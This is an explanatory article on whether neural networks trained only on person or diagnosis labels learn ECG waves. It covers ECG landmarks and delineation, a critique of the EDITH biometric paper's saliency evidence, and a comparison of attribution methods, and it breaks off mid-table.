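# Whether neural networks learn ECG waves without being taught them, and how to test the claim

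## The heartbeat signal, its landmarks, and networks trained on labels

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. Electrodes on the skin pick up small voltages as the heart muscle activates and recovers. A normal heartbeat produces three deflections: a low P wave, a tall, narrow QRS complex and a broad T wave. Doctors have read these deflections for more than a century. In the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks on ECGs to diagnose disease or recognise individual people, usually without marking where any wave begins or ends. Some researchers have concluded that their networks learned the P wave, QRS complex and T wave unaided.

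A standard clinical recording has 12 channels, called leads, and each lead shows the same electrical activity from a different direction. A computer stores each lead as a list of numbers. Ten seconds at 500 samples per second gives 5,000 numbers, and nothing in the list marks which ones belong to a wave.

### One heartbeat, in order

A heartbeat starts in the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. Electrical activation spreading across them produces the P wave. In a healthy man with a heart rate of 60 beats per minute, the P wave typically lasts about 110 milliseconds (ms) and rises about 0.15 millivolts (mV), according to GlobalSpec's *Advanced Methods and Tools for ECG Data Analysis*.

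The activation then passes to the ventricles, the lower chambers that drive blood out of the heart. This produces the QRS complex, which is about 100 ms long and 1.5 mV high, ten times the height of the P wave. Q is the initial downward deflection, R the first upward one, and S the downward one that follows. Depending on the lead and the state of the heart, a complex may have no Q, no R or no S, according to Cascino and Shea's *Electrocardiography*. The atria recover at the same time, but the much larger QRS complex masks the signal of their recovery, as CV Physiology's *Heart Model* explains.

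The T wave comes last and reflects the recovery of the ventricles. It is about 0.3 mV high, a fifth the height of the QRS complex. Florida Health Finder's *Electrocardiogram* gives its duration as roughly 160 ms. It is wider than the QRS complex because the ventricles recover more slowly than they activate. Some people also have a small U wave after it.

Doctors measure both these waves and the distances between them. Cascino and Shea give the normal adult ranges below, except for the RR value, which comes from simple arithmetic.

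| Interval | From | To | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | start of the P wave | start of the QRS complex | 100–200 ms |
| QRS | start of the QRS complex | end of the QRS complex | 70–100 ms |
| QT, corrected for heart rate | start of the QRS complex | end of the T wave | 350–450 ms in men, 360–460 ms in women |
| RR | one R peak | the next R peak | 1,000 ms at 60 beats per minute |

The QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so the correction for heart rate divides it by the square root of the RR interval, with both intervals in seconds.

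All of these values change within one person. *Learning Cardiac Features* (Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues, 2026) used ECGs from 1,651 adults who pedalled an exercise bike to exhaustion. Their average heart rate rose from 85 to 136 beats per minute. In the one patient whose traces the paper shows, the P wave grew, the R wave shrank and the stretch around the T wave changed shape.

### Finding the landmarks

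A fiducial point is a landmark in the heartbeat, such as the R peak or the start of the P wave, used to take measurements. A fiducial feature is a measurement defined by these points, such as QRS duration or T-wave height. Delineation is the task of locating the start and end of every wave.

Detection usually starts with the R peak, because it is the tallest and steepest part of the beat. *A Real-Time QRS Detection Algorithm* (Pan and Tompkins, 1985) describes the classic method, which was built for the microprocessors of the time. The algorithm filters the signal to keep frequencies of about 5 to 12 cycles per second, where the QRS complex is strong and muscle noise and drift are weak. It computes the slope at each sample and squares it, which makes steep stretches stand out. It then averages the result over a sliding window of 150 ms and reports a QRS complex wherever the average crosses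 a threshold that adapts to recent peaks. After each detection it ignores the next 200 ms, since the ventricles cannot activate again so soon. If a second candidate arrives within 360 ms with less than half the slope of the first, the algorithm labels it a T wave. On 24 hours of hand-checked recordings, it found 99.3% of the QRS complexes.

Such methods can still fail on noisy recordings. In *QRS detection in single-lead, telehealth electrocardiogram signals*, Kristof, Kapsecker and colleagues (2024) tested 18 open-source detectors using the F1 score, which combines the share of true complexes found with the share of detections that are correct. Twelve detectors scored 0.96 or more on ECGs recorded under supervision. On poor-quality recordings that people made at home with a handheld device, the best three scored only 0.78 to 0.84.

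The P wave is harder to locate because it is small, and the T wave is harder because it fades into the baseline or merges with a U wave, so deciding where it ends often takes judgement. For these waves, researchers now mostly train a neural network on examples that cardiologists marked by hand. *Decoder Design Matters for ECG Delineation* (Scharpf, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a common setup in which the network assigns every sample to one of four classes. The first and last samples in each unbroken run labelled as a wave become that wave's onset and offset.

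The same landmarks remain hardest to locate even when networks are trained on labels. The network in *Self-Trained Model for ECG Complex Delineation* (2024) located QRS onsets with an F1 score of 0.993, P onsets with 0.961 and T-wave ends with 0.940. The spread of its timing errors was 10 ms at the start of the QRS complex and 29 ms at the start of the T wave. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) reports perfect detection of QRS complexes, but its software needs an extra search for P waves that the network often misses, and about 6% of the P waves it then reports are false. For the intervals that doctors use, the best results are now close to human measurements. *Explainable electrocardiogram interpretation using deep learning–based semantic segmentation* (van der Harst and van Es, 2026) reports average errors under 2 ms for the PR, QRS and QT intervals, with a spread of 7 to 16 ms, from a network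 trained on 1,931 annotated ECGs.

Small average errors can be misleading, though. *Neural Network-based ECG Delineation*, by Ngomseu Tchoupe, Diaw and colleagues, reports average errors of 3.9 to 6.8 ms for a trained network, against 14 to 31 ms for an older method. It also acknowledges that the network seemed only to be guessing a position within a range for the start and end of the QRS complex. The network's input was a beat-aligned window, a stretch of signal cut so that the QRS peak always falls at the same sample (here, 400 ms in). In such a window, the start of the QRS complex hardly moves from one person to the next, so a network that gave nearly the same answer every time would score quite well.

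### Recognising people with and without the landmarks

People's hearts differ enough in shape, position and timing that an ECG can identify the person it came from. Meltzer and Luengo (2025), in *ECG-Based Biometric Recognition*, trace the research back to 2001 and sort the methods by the features they use. Fiducial methods delineate the beat and compare measurements such as PR interval, QRS duration and wave heights. Non-fiducial methods instead describe the signal as a whole, for instance by its frequencies or by how well it matches a delayed copy of itself. Much of the field now uses neural networks that learn their own features from the raw signal, and *Hear the Heartbeat in Phases* (2026) lists these networks as a separate category.

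Meltzer and Luengo point out that most non-fiducial and learned methods still need at least a few fiducial points to cut the signal into beats. For example, Thiebaud and colleagues' network receives single beats of 400 samples, from 320 ms before the R peak to 480 ms after it. The network gets no labels for the P wave, but separate software has already found the R peak and put it at the same place in every example.

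Scagnetto (2026), in *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, trained one network on 13 fiducial features and another on the raw 12-lead signal, then tested both on about 20,000 people who had not appeared in training. The network trained on the features picked the right person as its first choice 35% of the time, and the network trained on the raw signal did so 81% of the time. The 13 features cover heart rate, durations, onsets and offsets, and the electrical direction of each wave. They include no wave heights, and five of them are combinations of the other eight. The gap shows that these features miss a lot of what distinguishes people. It does not prove that the raw-signal network uses something other than the waves, because some of what the features miss could be ordinary wave measurements.

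### What a convolutional network computes

Most of the networks in this field are one-dimensional convolutional networks. Their basic part is a filter, a short list of weights that slides along the signal. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and sets negative results to zero:

$$y_t = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, x_{t+i-1}\right)$$

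Here $x$ is the signal, $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $y_t$ is the filter's output at position $t$. Pan and Tompkins's slope step is a similar filter, with weights they chose by hand (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1, up to a scale factor). In a convolutional network, training sets the weights. The same weights apply at every position, so the network learns a feature independently of where it occurs (*Synthesis of Realistic ECG using Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2019). A layer has many filters, often 64 or more, and the next layer's filters slide over all their outputs together.

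Networks usually have a pooling step between layers, which shortens the signal by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small group of neighbours. Near the end, many networks apply global pooling, which *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) describes as collapsing the whole time axis into a single number per filter. That number can indicate that a steep rise occurred, but it keeps little information about when.

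The receptive field of a value inside the network is the stretch of the original signal that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a general formula for its size. A filter of $k$ samples adds $(k-1) \times j$ input samples, where $j$ is the spacing, in input samples, between neighbouring values at that depth. The delineation network of Ngomseu Tchoupe and colleagues uses filters of 7 samples on a signal recorded at 500 samples per second, and halves the number of samples after each of its first four layers. A value in the first layer depends on 7 samples (14 ms), which is only long enough to cover a slope. After the fourth halving, a value depends on 106 samples (212 ms), long enough to cover an entire P wave or QRS complex. After four more layers, it depends on 490 samples (980 ms), which is most of a heartbeat.

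The size of the receptive field limits what a network could have learned. A value with a receptive field of 14 ms, for example, cannot measure a PR interval. Yet *Optimizing Neural Network Scale for ECG Classification* (2023) argues that a small receptive field holds enough information to classify ECGs, and that a large one can make performance worse. If so, a network may not always need to relate one wave to another to diagnose well.

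The last layer turns the pooled values into one score per possible answer, such as a diagnosis or a person in the training set. For identification, developers often discard this layer after training and compare recordings using the list of numbers the previous layer produces for each, so that the system also works for people who weren't in the training set.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes some labelled examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the labels. Back-propagation works backwards from the loss to calculate its gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. *1D Convolutional Neural Networks and Applications* (2019) sets out this algorithm step by step. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats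 many thousands of times. The loss measures how well the network locates waves only if the labels give their locations.

The same calculation can hold the weights fixed and treat the signal as the variable. The gradient of an output score with respect to an input sample is the rate at which the score changes for small changes in the voltage at that sample alone. If the gradient is 2 per mV, raising the voltage there by 0.01 mV raises the score by about 0.02. Many saliency maps, which score each sample for how much it mattered to the output, start from this gradient.

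### Three ways to train, and the question they leave

Whether a network has been taught the waves depends on its training labels. Wave labels, as used in delineation, mark where each wave is. In a discrimination task, the network gets one label for a whole recording or beat, a name or a diagnosis, and no wave positions. A network trained without labels gets only signals. A typical exercise is to fill in a hidden part of a recording, and developers use this to pretrain foundation models, large networks that they later adapt to many tasks.

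Wave labels are rare because they are expensive to produce. The dataset behind *Self-Trained Model for ECG Complex Delineation* holds 530 recordings that two cardiologists marked by hand. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *IECG* that MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large hospital collection, has over 800,000 recordings with diagnoses but no marked waves. They pretrained their own model on that collection, but it still depended on wave labels indirectly. They steered it towards abnormal regions that a rule-based program had picked out, and that program relied on a delineation network trained with wave labels. When the model highlights the place where a P wave should be, this is not evidence that it learned about P waves without being taught, because it was trained to highlight such regions.

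Networks trained on diagnoses alone do very well. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists AUROCs of 0.973 for atrial fibrillation and flutter, two rhythm disorders of the atria, and 0.958 for high blood potassium. In the potassium test, the network caught 67.5% of cases and the doctors caught 23.5%, with almost equal rates of false alarms, though the researchers had raised the share of sick patients in the test sets. Several teams have also achieved AUROCs above 0.9 for a weakly pumping heart, which networks can detect even when experts see nothing wrong in the trace.

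Two more statistics help compare a network's internal values with measured waves. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. R squared is the share of the variation in a measurement that a model's predictions account for. It is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

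A high AUROC gives little information about how a network gets its answers. The network might compute something equivalent to the PR interval and the height of the T wave, or it might rely on slopes and textures that no cardiologist has named. So if a network trained only on names or diagnoses performs well, we still don't know whether it has found the waves.

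## What it means to say that a network learned a wave

The clearest version of the claim comes from EDITH, a system that identifies people from single heartbeats. Ibtehaz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) reported that their network had learned landmarks such as the Q, R and S waves "without any explicit supervision". They repeat the point in their conclusion and call it a remarkable achievement. Newer systems are more accurate, but EDITH's argument for learned waves is short and explicit, so it is easy to check step by step.

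### How EDITH works

EDITH contains two neural networks. The first searches a continuous recording for R peaks. Software then cuts a window of 256 samples around each peak, and the second network identifies the person from this window. The signal has 500 samples per second, so each window lasts 512 ms, with 128 ms before the R peak and 384 ms from the peak onwards. The software rescales every window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

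The identification network has three convolutional layers in a row, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, each 15 samples long. Pooling then summarises their outputs over blocks of 8, 16 and 32 samples. Another layer combines the pooled values into 128 numbers, and the last layer gives one score per person.

Most of the evidence about waves comes from the ECG-ID database. *ECG-ID Database* (Lugovaya, 2014) describes 310 recordings, each 20 seconds of a single lead, from 90 volunteers who were students, colleagues and friends of the database's creator. Ibtehaz and colleagues also used the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database (47 people), a smaller set of normal rhythms called NSRDB (18 people) and PTB, a hospital collection. From a single beat, the network identified the right person 96.2% of the time on ECG-ID, 98.2% on MIT-BIH, 99.5% on NSRDB and 99.7% on PTB. A majority vote over three to six consecutive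 beats raised accuracy to 100% on all four databases.

Accuracy falls when the training and test beats come from different recording sessions. On ECG-ID, single-beat accuracy was about 92%. On CYBHi, which has finger recordings from 63 people, it was 72% or 74%, depending on which session the network trained on. That still beat the previous best result by more than 10 percentage points. The longer gap between CYBHi sessions probably explains some of the difference between the two databases. Thiebaud and colleagues list the CYBHi sessions as about 104 days apart and the ECG-ID sessions as being on the same day.

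This matters for the claim about waves because accuracy within a session can come from the recording conditions as well as from the heart. Thiebaud and colleagues measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often. For a network that processed eight leads together, it rose from 1.7% within a session to 16.4% across sessions. For eight separate single-lead networks with their scores averaged, it rose from 1.0% to 5.6%. They suspect that joint processing lets a network learn the arrangement of the electrodes. Moving an electrode changes the shape of the QRS complex, so a network could rely on the right wave and still be detecting electrode placement.

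*Hear the Heartbeat in Phases* (January 2026) retrained EDITH with its own preprocessing and training schedule, and reports lower figures than the original. Accuracy on ECG-ID was 91.9% for people who were in the training set and 87.9% for people who were not.

### The argument, step by step

Two pictures support the claim that EDITH learned the waves. One shows the output of the 32 first-layer filters for one heartbeat from ECG-ID. Ibtehaz and colleagues pick out one filter that responds around the R wave, one for S and one for T, as well as one that only removes noise and one that turns the signal upside down. They say that these early outputs give only a rough idea of the features.

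The other picture shows saliency maps for three people. The score for each sample is the size of the gradient of the loss at that sample:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $x_i$ is the voltage at sample $i$. Person 1 has a clear S wave and a vague Q wave, and Person 12 has the reverse. The maps highlight the Q and S regions, where Ibtehaz and colleagues say one would look to tell these two people apart. The maps also highlight the R peak, which is prominent in both people. Person 13 has a less dominant R peak, and the map gives it little weight.

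The paper does not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. The identification network's training labels were names, with no wave positions.
2. Some of its filters respond where the R, S and T waves are.
3. Its saliency maps are high on the Q, R and S waves, and they differ between people in ways that match their heartbeats.
4. A network that responds to the waves in these ways has identified them.

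The P wave is not in this list, so whatever EDITH shows about the QRS complex, it is not evidence that a network discovered the P wave.

### One landmark came with the data

The identification network trained on names alone, but Ibtehaz and colleagues trained EDITH's R-peak detector on marked R peaks from ECG-ID, with a target signal that was 1 at each peak and 0 elsewhere. They describe these marks as manual annotations, but according to Lugovaya they are the unaudited output of an automatic detector, so EDITH's detector learned to copy another detector. This does not change the argument much, since the identification network benefits from the R-peak positions however they were marked.

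The benefit is large because the start of the QRS complex hardly moves in beat-aligned windows like these, where the R peak is always at sample 64, counting from 0. In *R-wave peak time at lead II in Chinese healthy adults* (2016), Deng, Chen and colleagues measured the time from the start of the QRS complex to the R peak in 2,400 people. The average was 30 ms, and 95% of the men fell between 20 and 40 ms. At 500 samples per second, that puts the start of the complex between samples 44 and 54 for nearly everybody.

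Alignment acts as hidden supervision. Even without an "S wave" label, the network receives data arranged so that the S wave nearly always falls in the same few columns. It can therefore use the values in those columns without having to find the wave.

Aligning heartbeats on the R peak helps more with some waves than with others. The P wave can start much earlier in one person than in another, and the T wave shifts with heart rate, so their positions still vary a fair amount after alignment. The positions of the Q, R and S waves, the three named in the saliency claim, vary least.

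### How much of each wave the window holds

The window starts only 128 ms before the R peak, so it may not include the P wave. *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database* (Palhares, Marcolino and colleagues, 2017) gives reference values from 486,014 Brazilian patients. For men aged 30 to 39, the median durations are 110 ms for the P wave, 150 ms for the PR interval, 96 ms for the QRS complex and 392 ms for the QT interval. Together with the 30 ms from the start of the QRS complex to the R peak, these values show roughly where each wave falls relative to the window.

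| Landmark | Time relative to R peak | Sample in EDITH's window (0–255) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of P wave | −180 ms | before the window |
| End of P wave | −70 ms | 29 |
| Start of QRS complex | −30 ms | 49 |
| R peak | 0 ms | 64 |
| End of QRS complex | +66 ms | 97 |
| End of T wave | +362 ms | 245 |

The window therefore covers the P wave from −128 ms to −70 ms, which is 58 ms out of 110, or just over half. For women of the same age, it covers 60 ms out of 106. In both cases it covers the later part of the wave. The start of the P wave falls inside the window only if the PR interval is under about 98 ms, and in this age group 99% of men have a PR interval of at least 108 ms and 99% of women have one of at least 102 ms.

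These sums combine medians of separate measurements, which may not occur together in any one person, and the 30 ms comes from a different lead than the one in ECG-ID. Other reasonable inputs put a smaller share of the P wave in the window. *Delayed intrinsicoid deflection* gives 50 ms as the normal upper limit for the time to the R peak, which leaves only 38 ms of the P wave in the window, about a third. The averages for younger men at a Nigerian clinic, reported in *Sex and Age Differences in Electrocardiographic Parameters Among Adults With Normal ECGs*, leave a little under half.

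EDITH's identification network could not have learned to measure a PR interval or a P-wave duration in a typical person, because both measurements begin at the start of the P wave, which is missing from the input. The T wave typically ends about 20 ms before the window does, but the window cuts it short in people with long QT intervals. Thiebaud and colleagues' windows start much earlier, 320 ms before the peak, and include the whole P wave in almost all healthy adults.

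The same arithmetic shows what goes wrong when a wave is identified only by its position. *Hear the Heartbeat in Phases* divides each beat into four segments based only on distance from the R peak, and uses a separate part of the network for each. It labels them "P" (400 to 100 ms before the peak), "QRS" (100 ms before to 100 ms after), "ST" (100 to 400 ms after) and "T/U" (400 to 800 ms after). But in the typical man above, the T wave is over by 362 ms after the peak, before the "T/U" segment begins. At this group's median heart rate of 65 beats per minute, the next beat's P wave starts about 743 ms after the R peak, so the "T/U" segment contains part of that P wave instead.

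The paper does describe these windows as approximate. Still, the system identified 97.5% of beats correctly on ECG-ID, even though the input to its T-wave component would usually have contained hardly any of the T wave. Someone who found that this component mattered to the output and concluded that the network relies on the T wave would be wrong, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the accuracy.

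### Would any filter respond at the R peak?

EDITH's first-layer filters cover 15 samples, or about 30 ms, which is less than a fifth of a typical T wave. A filter this short can respond to a gentle slope or a raised voltage, but it cannot distinguish a T wave from another hump with the same slope and height.

The R peak has the opposite problem, because nearly everything responds to it. Suppose the weights of a filter are random, with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and ignore the constant term and the rescaling. The output $y$ at one position is the sum of the weights times the 15 voltages beneath them, and its variance over different random filters is

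$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{15} x_i^2$$

The typical size of a random filter's response depends only on how large the voltages are. If each wave is drawn as a triangle with the typical height given in the previous section, the filter's response, without any training, is typically about four times as large at the R peak as at the top of the T wave, and more than eight times as large as at the top of the P wave.

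An untrained filter can also look like an S-wave detector on a plot. If its weights are mostly negative, it turns the tall R wave into a negative value, which the network sets to zero, and the downward S wave into a positive value, which the network keeps. Among 32 untrained filters, some would probably seem to pick out R and others S. The filter that responds around the T wave is perhaps the most interesting of the three, since it is less likely to arise by chance when the QRS complex is so much larger.

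Pan and Tompkins's hand-designed slope filter also responds strongly to every QRS complex, but few people would say that it has learned what a QRS complex is.

The obvious control is to make the same plot for a copy of the network with random weights, and a whole family of tests builds on this idea. Ibtehaz and colleagues show only the trained network. They also chose the named filters by looking at the outputs for one heartbeat, and with 32 outputs to choose from, some will line up with a wave. A fairer test would define "responds at S" beforehand, count the filters that meet the definition across many people, and compare that count with the one for untrained networks.

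### Five things that "learned" can mean

Even if the filters and saliency maps passed all of these checks, it would still be unclear what they had established, because people use "learned" for at least five different claims. The depth of the S wave can illustrate them.

1. The output is sensitive to the region. Changing the voltage where the S wave lies changes the network's score.
2. The measurement is encoded. A probe, which is a simple model trained on the network's internal activations, can predict the depth of the S wave in people who were not in the probe's training set.
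3. The measurement is used. If a researcher changes the activations so that the encoded depth changes and leaves everything else alone, the output changes too.
4. An internal variable follows the wave. The output depends on some quantity inside the network that keeps tracking the S wave when the wave comes earlier, comes later or changes shape. If the S wave is missing, this quantity does not treat whatever is in its usual place as an S wave.
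5. That variable plays the role it plays in clinical reasoning. The network combines it with other measurements in roughly the way a cardiologist would.

It is possible to be exact about what following a wave requires. Let $x^{(\tau)}$ be the same recording with the whole heartbeat moved $\tau$ ms later, let $d$ be the network's internal estimate of the S wave's depth and let $p$ be its internal estimate of the wave's position. Then

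$$d\left(x^{(\tau)}\right) = d(x), \qquad p\left(x^{(\tau)}\right) = p(x) + \tau$$

Moving the beat doesn't change the S wave's depth, but it changes the wave's position by exactly the amount of the move. A network need not store both. If it stores only the depth, the first equation is the one to test. Another version of the test should move or widen only the S wave and keep the rest of the beat fixed, because otherwise the variable might be tracking the neighboring R peak.

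The PR interval is a better example of the clinical role because it involves a relation between two waves. To a cardiologist, an interval over 200 ms suggests slow conduction from the atria to the ventricles. A network that uses the interval this way should raise its score for slow conduction by the same amount whether the P wave comes earlier or the QRS complex comes later. A network that only detects a flat stretch at a certain place before the R peak might classify the same patients correctly but fail this test.

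The list runs from weak claims to strong ones, except that the two weakest, sensitivity and encoding, do not imply each other. A network can react to the S region without representing the depth of the wave, and it can represent the depth in its activations without using it to produce its output. Encoding is also easy to achieve, since the raw signal already contains the S wave and even an untrained layer may pass it along.

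Ibtehaz and colleagues write that their saliency analysis shows the model can identify the landmarks and make its prediction accordingly. This claim goes beyond sensitivity, which is what saliency maps bear on. Identifying a landmark normally means being able to find it even when it is somewhere else, so their wording suggests that the model has something like an internal variable that follows the wave.

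### A classifier that reads one sample

A constructed example shows how far apart these claims can be. Take two people whose beats all come in EDITH's windows, with the R peak at sample 64. Person A has a deep S wave that reaches −0.4 mV, and Person B has a shallow one that reaches −0.05 mV. In both, the lowest point comes 36 ms after the R peak, which is sample 82. The classifier ignores the other 255 samples and computes

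$$\text{score} = -x_{82} - 0.2$$

with the voltage in millivolts and no rescaling. If the score is positive it answers A, and otherwise B. Person A scores 0.2 and Person B scores −0.15, so the classifier gets both right.

The gradient of the score is −1 at sample 82 and zero everywhere else. A saliency map is therefore a single spike in the middle of the S wave, with no noise, for every beat of both people. Drawn over the heartbeat, it would look like excellent evidence that the classifier had discovered the S wave.

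On aligned beats, it also does well on the next two claims, because it both encodes and uses the S wave's depth. The score is a straight-line function of the depth, so a probe could recover the depth from the score almost perfectly. The decision depends on the depth, so changing the depth changes the answer.

If the window starts 40 ms later, perhaps because the R-peak detector made a mistake, sample 82 holds the voltage from 76 ms after the R peak. By then the QRS complex has typically ended, and the sample falls in the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. The voltage there is close to zero for both people, so both score about −0.2 and the classifier labels everyone B. If the window starts 40 ms too early instead, sample 82 lands 4 ms before the R peak, almost at the top of the R wave, and everyone is again labeled B. The saliency map has the same single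 spike at sample 82 in all three cases, so it marks a position in the window rather than the S wave itself.

A wider QRS complex can also break the classifier. The S wave might reach its lowest point 10 ms later, and the classifier would then read the slope leading down to it. The classifier would also fail if we replaced the S wave with a short rectangular pulse of −0.4 mV, because it would still output A.

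One might object that EDITH's saliency maps differ from person to person, while this classifier's map never changes. But that takes only a small addition. Give the classifier a separate list of weights for each person, let it turn the resulting scores into probabilities in the usual way, and take the gradient of the loss as Ibtehaz and colleagues did. For a beat from person $y$, the gradient at sample $i$ is

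$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k p_k\, w_{k,i} - w_{y,i}$$

where $w_{k,i}$ is the weight that person $k$ has at sample $i$, and $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to person $k$. The map is high wherever the weights for the right person differ from the average weights of the people the classifier considers likely. It will look different for each person, and it will often be high where that person's heartbeat is unusual. Yet every weight still belongs to a fixed sample, and nothing in the classifier can find a wave. The differences between Persons 1, 12 and 13 are what one would expect if EDITH had learned to locate the Q and S waves, and they are also what one might well see if it hadn't.

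EDITH is much more complicated than this. Its filters slide along the signal, and pooling lets it tolerate small shifts. But after three layers of 15-sample filters, each value inside the network depends on only 43 samples (86 ms), slightly shorter than a typical QRS complex. The pooling blocks stay in order, and the next layer has a separate weight for each block, so it can easily learn a rule such as "a steep fall in this block means Person 7". The smallest blocks cover 16 ms, so a shift of 40 ms moves a feature into a different block.

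There is also a hint that networks of this kind depend on fixed positions. Ibtehaz and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that even a slight error in the R-peak position can drastically reduce the accuracy of a single-beat system. They sensibly give this as the reason for building a better detector, but it seems hard to reconcile with the claim about landmarks. A network that could find the Q, R and S waves by itself should not be affected much by a slight error in the R-peak position it is given.

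### What can be said for the original claim

The best reply is that a network does not need aligned heartbeats. In *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring*, Pinto (2023) cut recordings into five-second pieces without detecting any landmark, and a network identified 290 people with 97.7% accuracy, relying mostly on the QRS complex. A heartbeat can start anywhere in such a piece, so a classifier that relied on a fixed position, such as sample 82, would be close to useless, and the network must be responding to something that moves with the beat.

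This is a serious answer to the worry that networks merely read fixed columns, and it makes it plausible that a network like EDITH could have learned to follow the QRS complex if the task had required it. It does not show that EDITH did, because with aligned beats, reading fixed columns lowers the training loss just as well. Even with blind cuts, the network might be following a steep edge of a certain size, which sliding filters detect wherever it occurs. Whether that counts as following the QRS complex depends on what else the network does with the edge.

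Ibtehaz and colleagues can also point out that alignment fixes where features fall in the window but not which of them matter. The network had to learn from the names alone which of the window's 256 samples distinguish one person from another. If the maps are right, training led it to the same small deflections that earlier researchers had measured by hand, which the R-peak detector did not pick out for it.

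They may have meant no more than this. Their claim includes the word "explicit", which is accurate for the identification network because it had no wave labels. They say they looked inside the model to confirm that it learns meaningful information and to help defend it against forged signals. Finding that the network is sensitive to the QRS region serves the first purpose, because it is evidence against the network identifying people by background noise between beats. In a small trial, they also recorded nine new people with a different device at 125 samples per second, converted the signals to 500, and ran them through the networks trained on ECG-ID. Without any retraining, the 128-number descriptions of the beats formed a separate cluster for each person. This suggests that the networks learned more than the quirks of one recording device, but the trial cannot show whether they find waves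 or only read fixed positions, because these beats were also aligned on the R peak.

In the weak sense, the claim is that a network trained on names became sensitive to the part of the beat where the Q, R and S waves are. That is believable, and the paper's evidence gives it some support, though three people out of 90 is a small sample. But "learned the fiducial landmarks" is easily read in the strong sense, that the network finds the waves and measures them. Later researchers have been more cautious. In 2026, Thiebaud and colleagues reported much better results across sessions and argued that people have a largely stable cardiac signature, but they listed the limited interpretability of the learned features as a weakness of their work and did not say which waves make up the signature.

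## What a saliency map measures on a heartbeat signal

EDITH's saliency maps used a single formula, the size of the gradient of the loss. About a dozen formulas are now common, and they do not all measure the same thing. Some measure how sensitive the output is to each sample, some how much each sample contributed to the output, and some where in the signal a late layer was active. On an ECG, several of them tend to give the QRS complex a high score whatever the network learned. We can therefore learn little from a high QRS score until we know how high it would have been regardless of training.

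### The main formulas

Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for one person or diagnosis, and $x_i$ the voltage at sample $i$. The plain gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, often flickers from one sample to the next. SmoothGrad steadies it by averaging over $n$ copies of the signal, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_j$:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_j)$$

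Both measure sensitivity. Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, is meant to measure contribution, which is how much of the score comes from a sample having its actual voltage instead of zero. As *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out, this implicitly uses zero as the reference, so a sample close to zero gets an attribution close to zero even if the score is very sensitive to it.

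Integrated gradients makes the reference explicit. The user picks a reference signal $x'$, and the method averages the gradient along a straight line from $x'$ to the real signal:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) derives this from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all samples, of the gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Adding up those changes along the whole line gives $S(x) - S(x')$, the difference in score between this ECG and the reference, and each sample's attribution is its part of that difference.

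DeepLIFT divides up the same difference in another way. It compares the network's internal activations for the two signals and passes the differences back layer by layer. Shapley values, which come from game theory, switch samples from their reference values to their real ones in every possible order and average the change that sample $i$ makes. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the formula, here with $N$ for the set of all $n$ samples and $v(A)$ for the score when only the samples in $A$ have their real values:

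$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

A window of 256 samples has about $10^{77}$ subsets, so in practice everyone approximates.

Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer instead of the input. If $A_{k,t}$ is the output of filter $k$ at position $t$, and $a_k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that filter's output, averaged over all positions, the map is

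$$M_t = \max\Big(0, \sum_k a_k A_{k,t}\Big)$$

A saliency map computed from a convolutional layer is high where filters that raise the network's score are active, but it has only as many positions as the layer. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) examined a network that predicted sex from ten-second ECGs. Its last convolutional layer had only five positions, so a map from that layer would have one value for every two seconds, or about two heartbeats. They used the layer before it to get a finer map, but two physicians still could not match the highlighted areas to any consistent part of the waveform.

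### One heartbeat, four samples

A small example shows how much the choice of formula matters. In it, a heartbeat has four samples, one each from the P wave, the R peak, the ST segment and the T wave, and a network multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results. The ST segment should be near zero, but in this patient it is raised to 0.1 mV.

| | P | R | ST | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage (mV) | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
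| Plain gradient (the weights) | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, flat reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, same beat with ST at zero as reference | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

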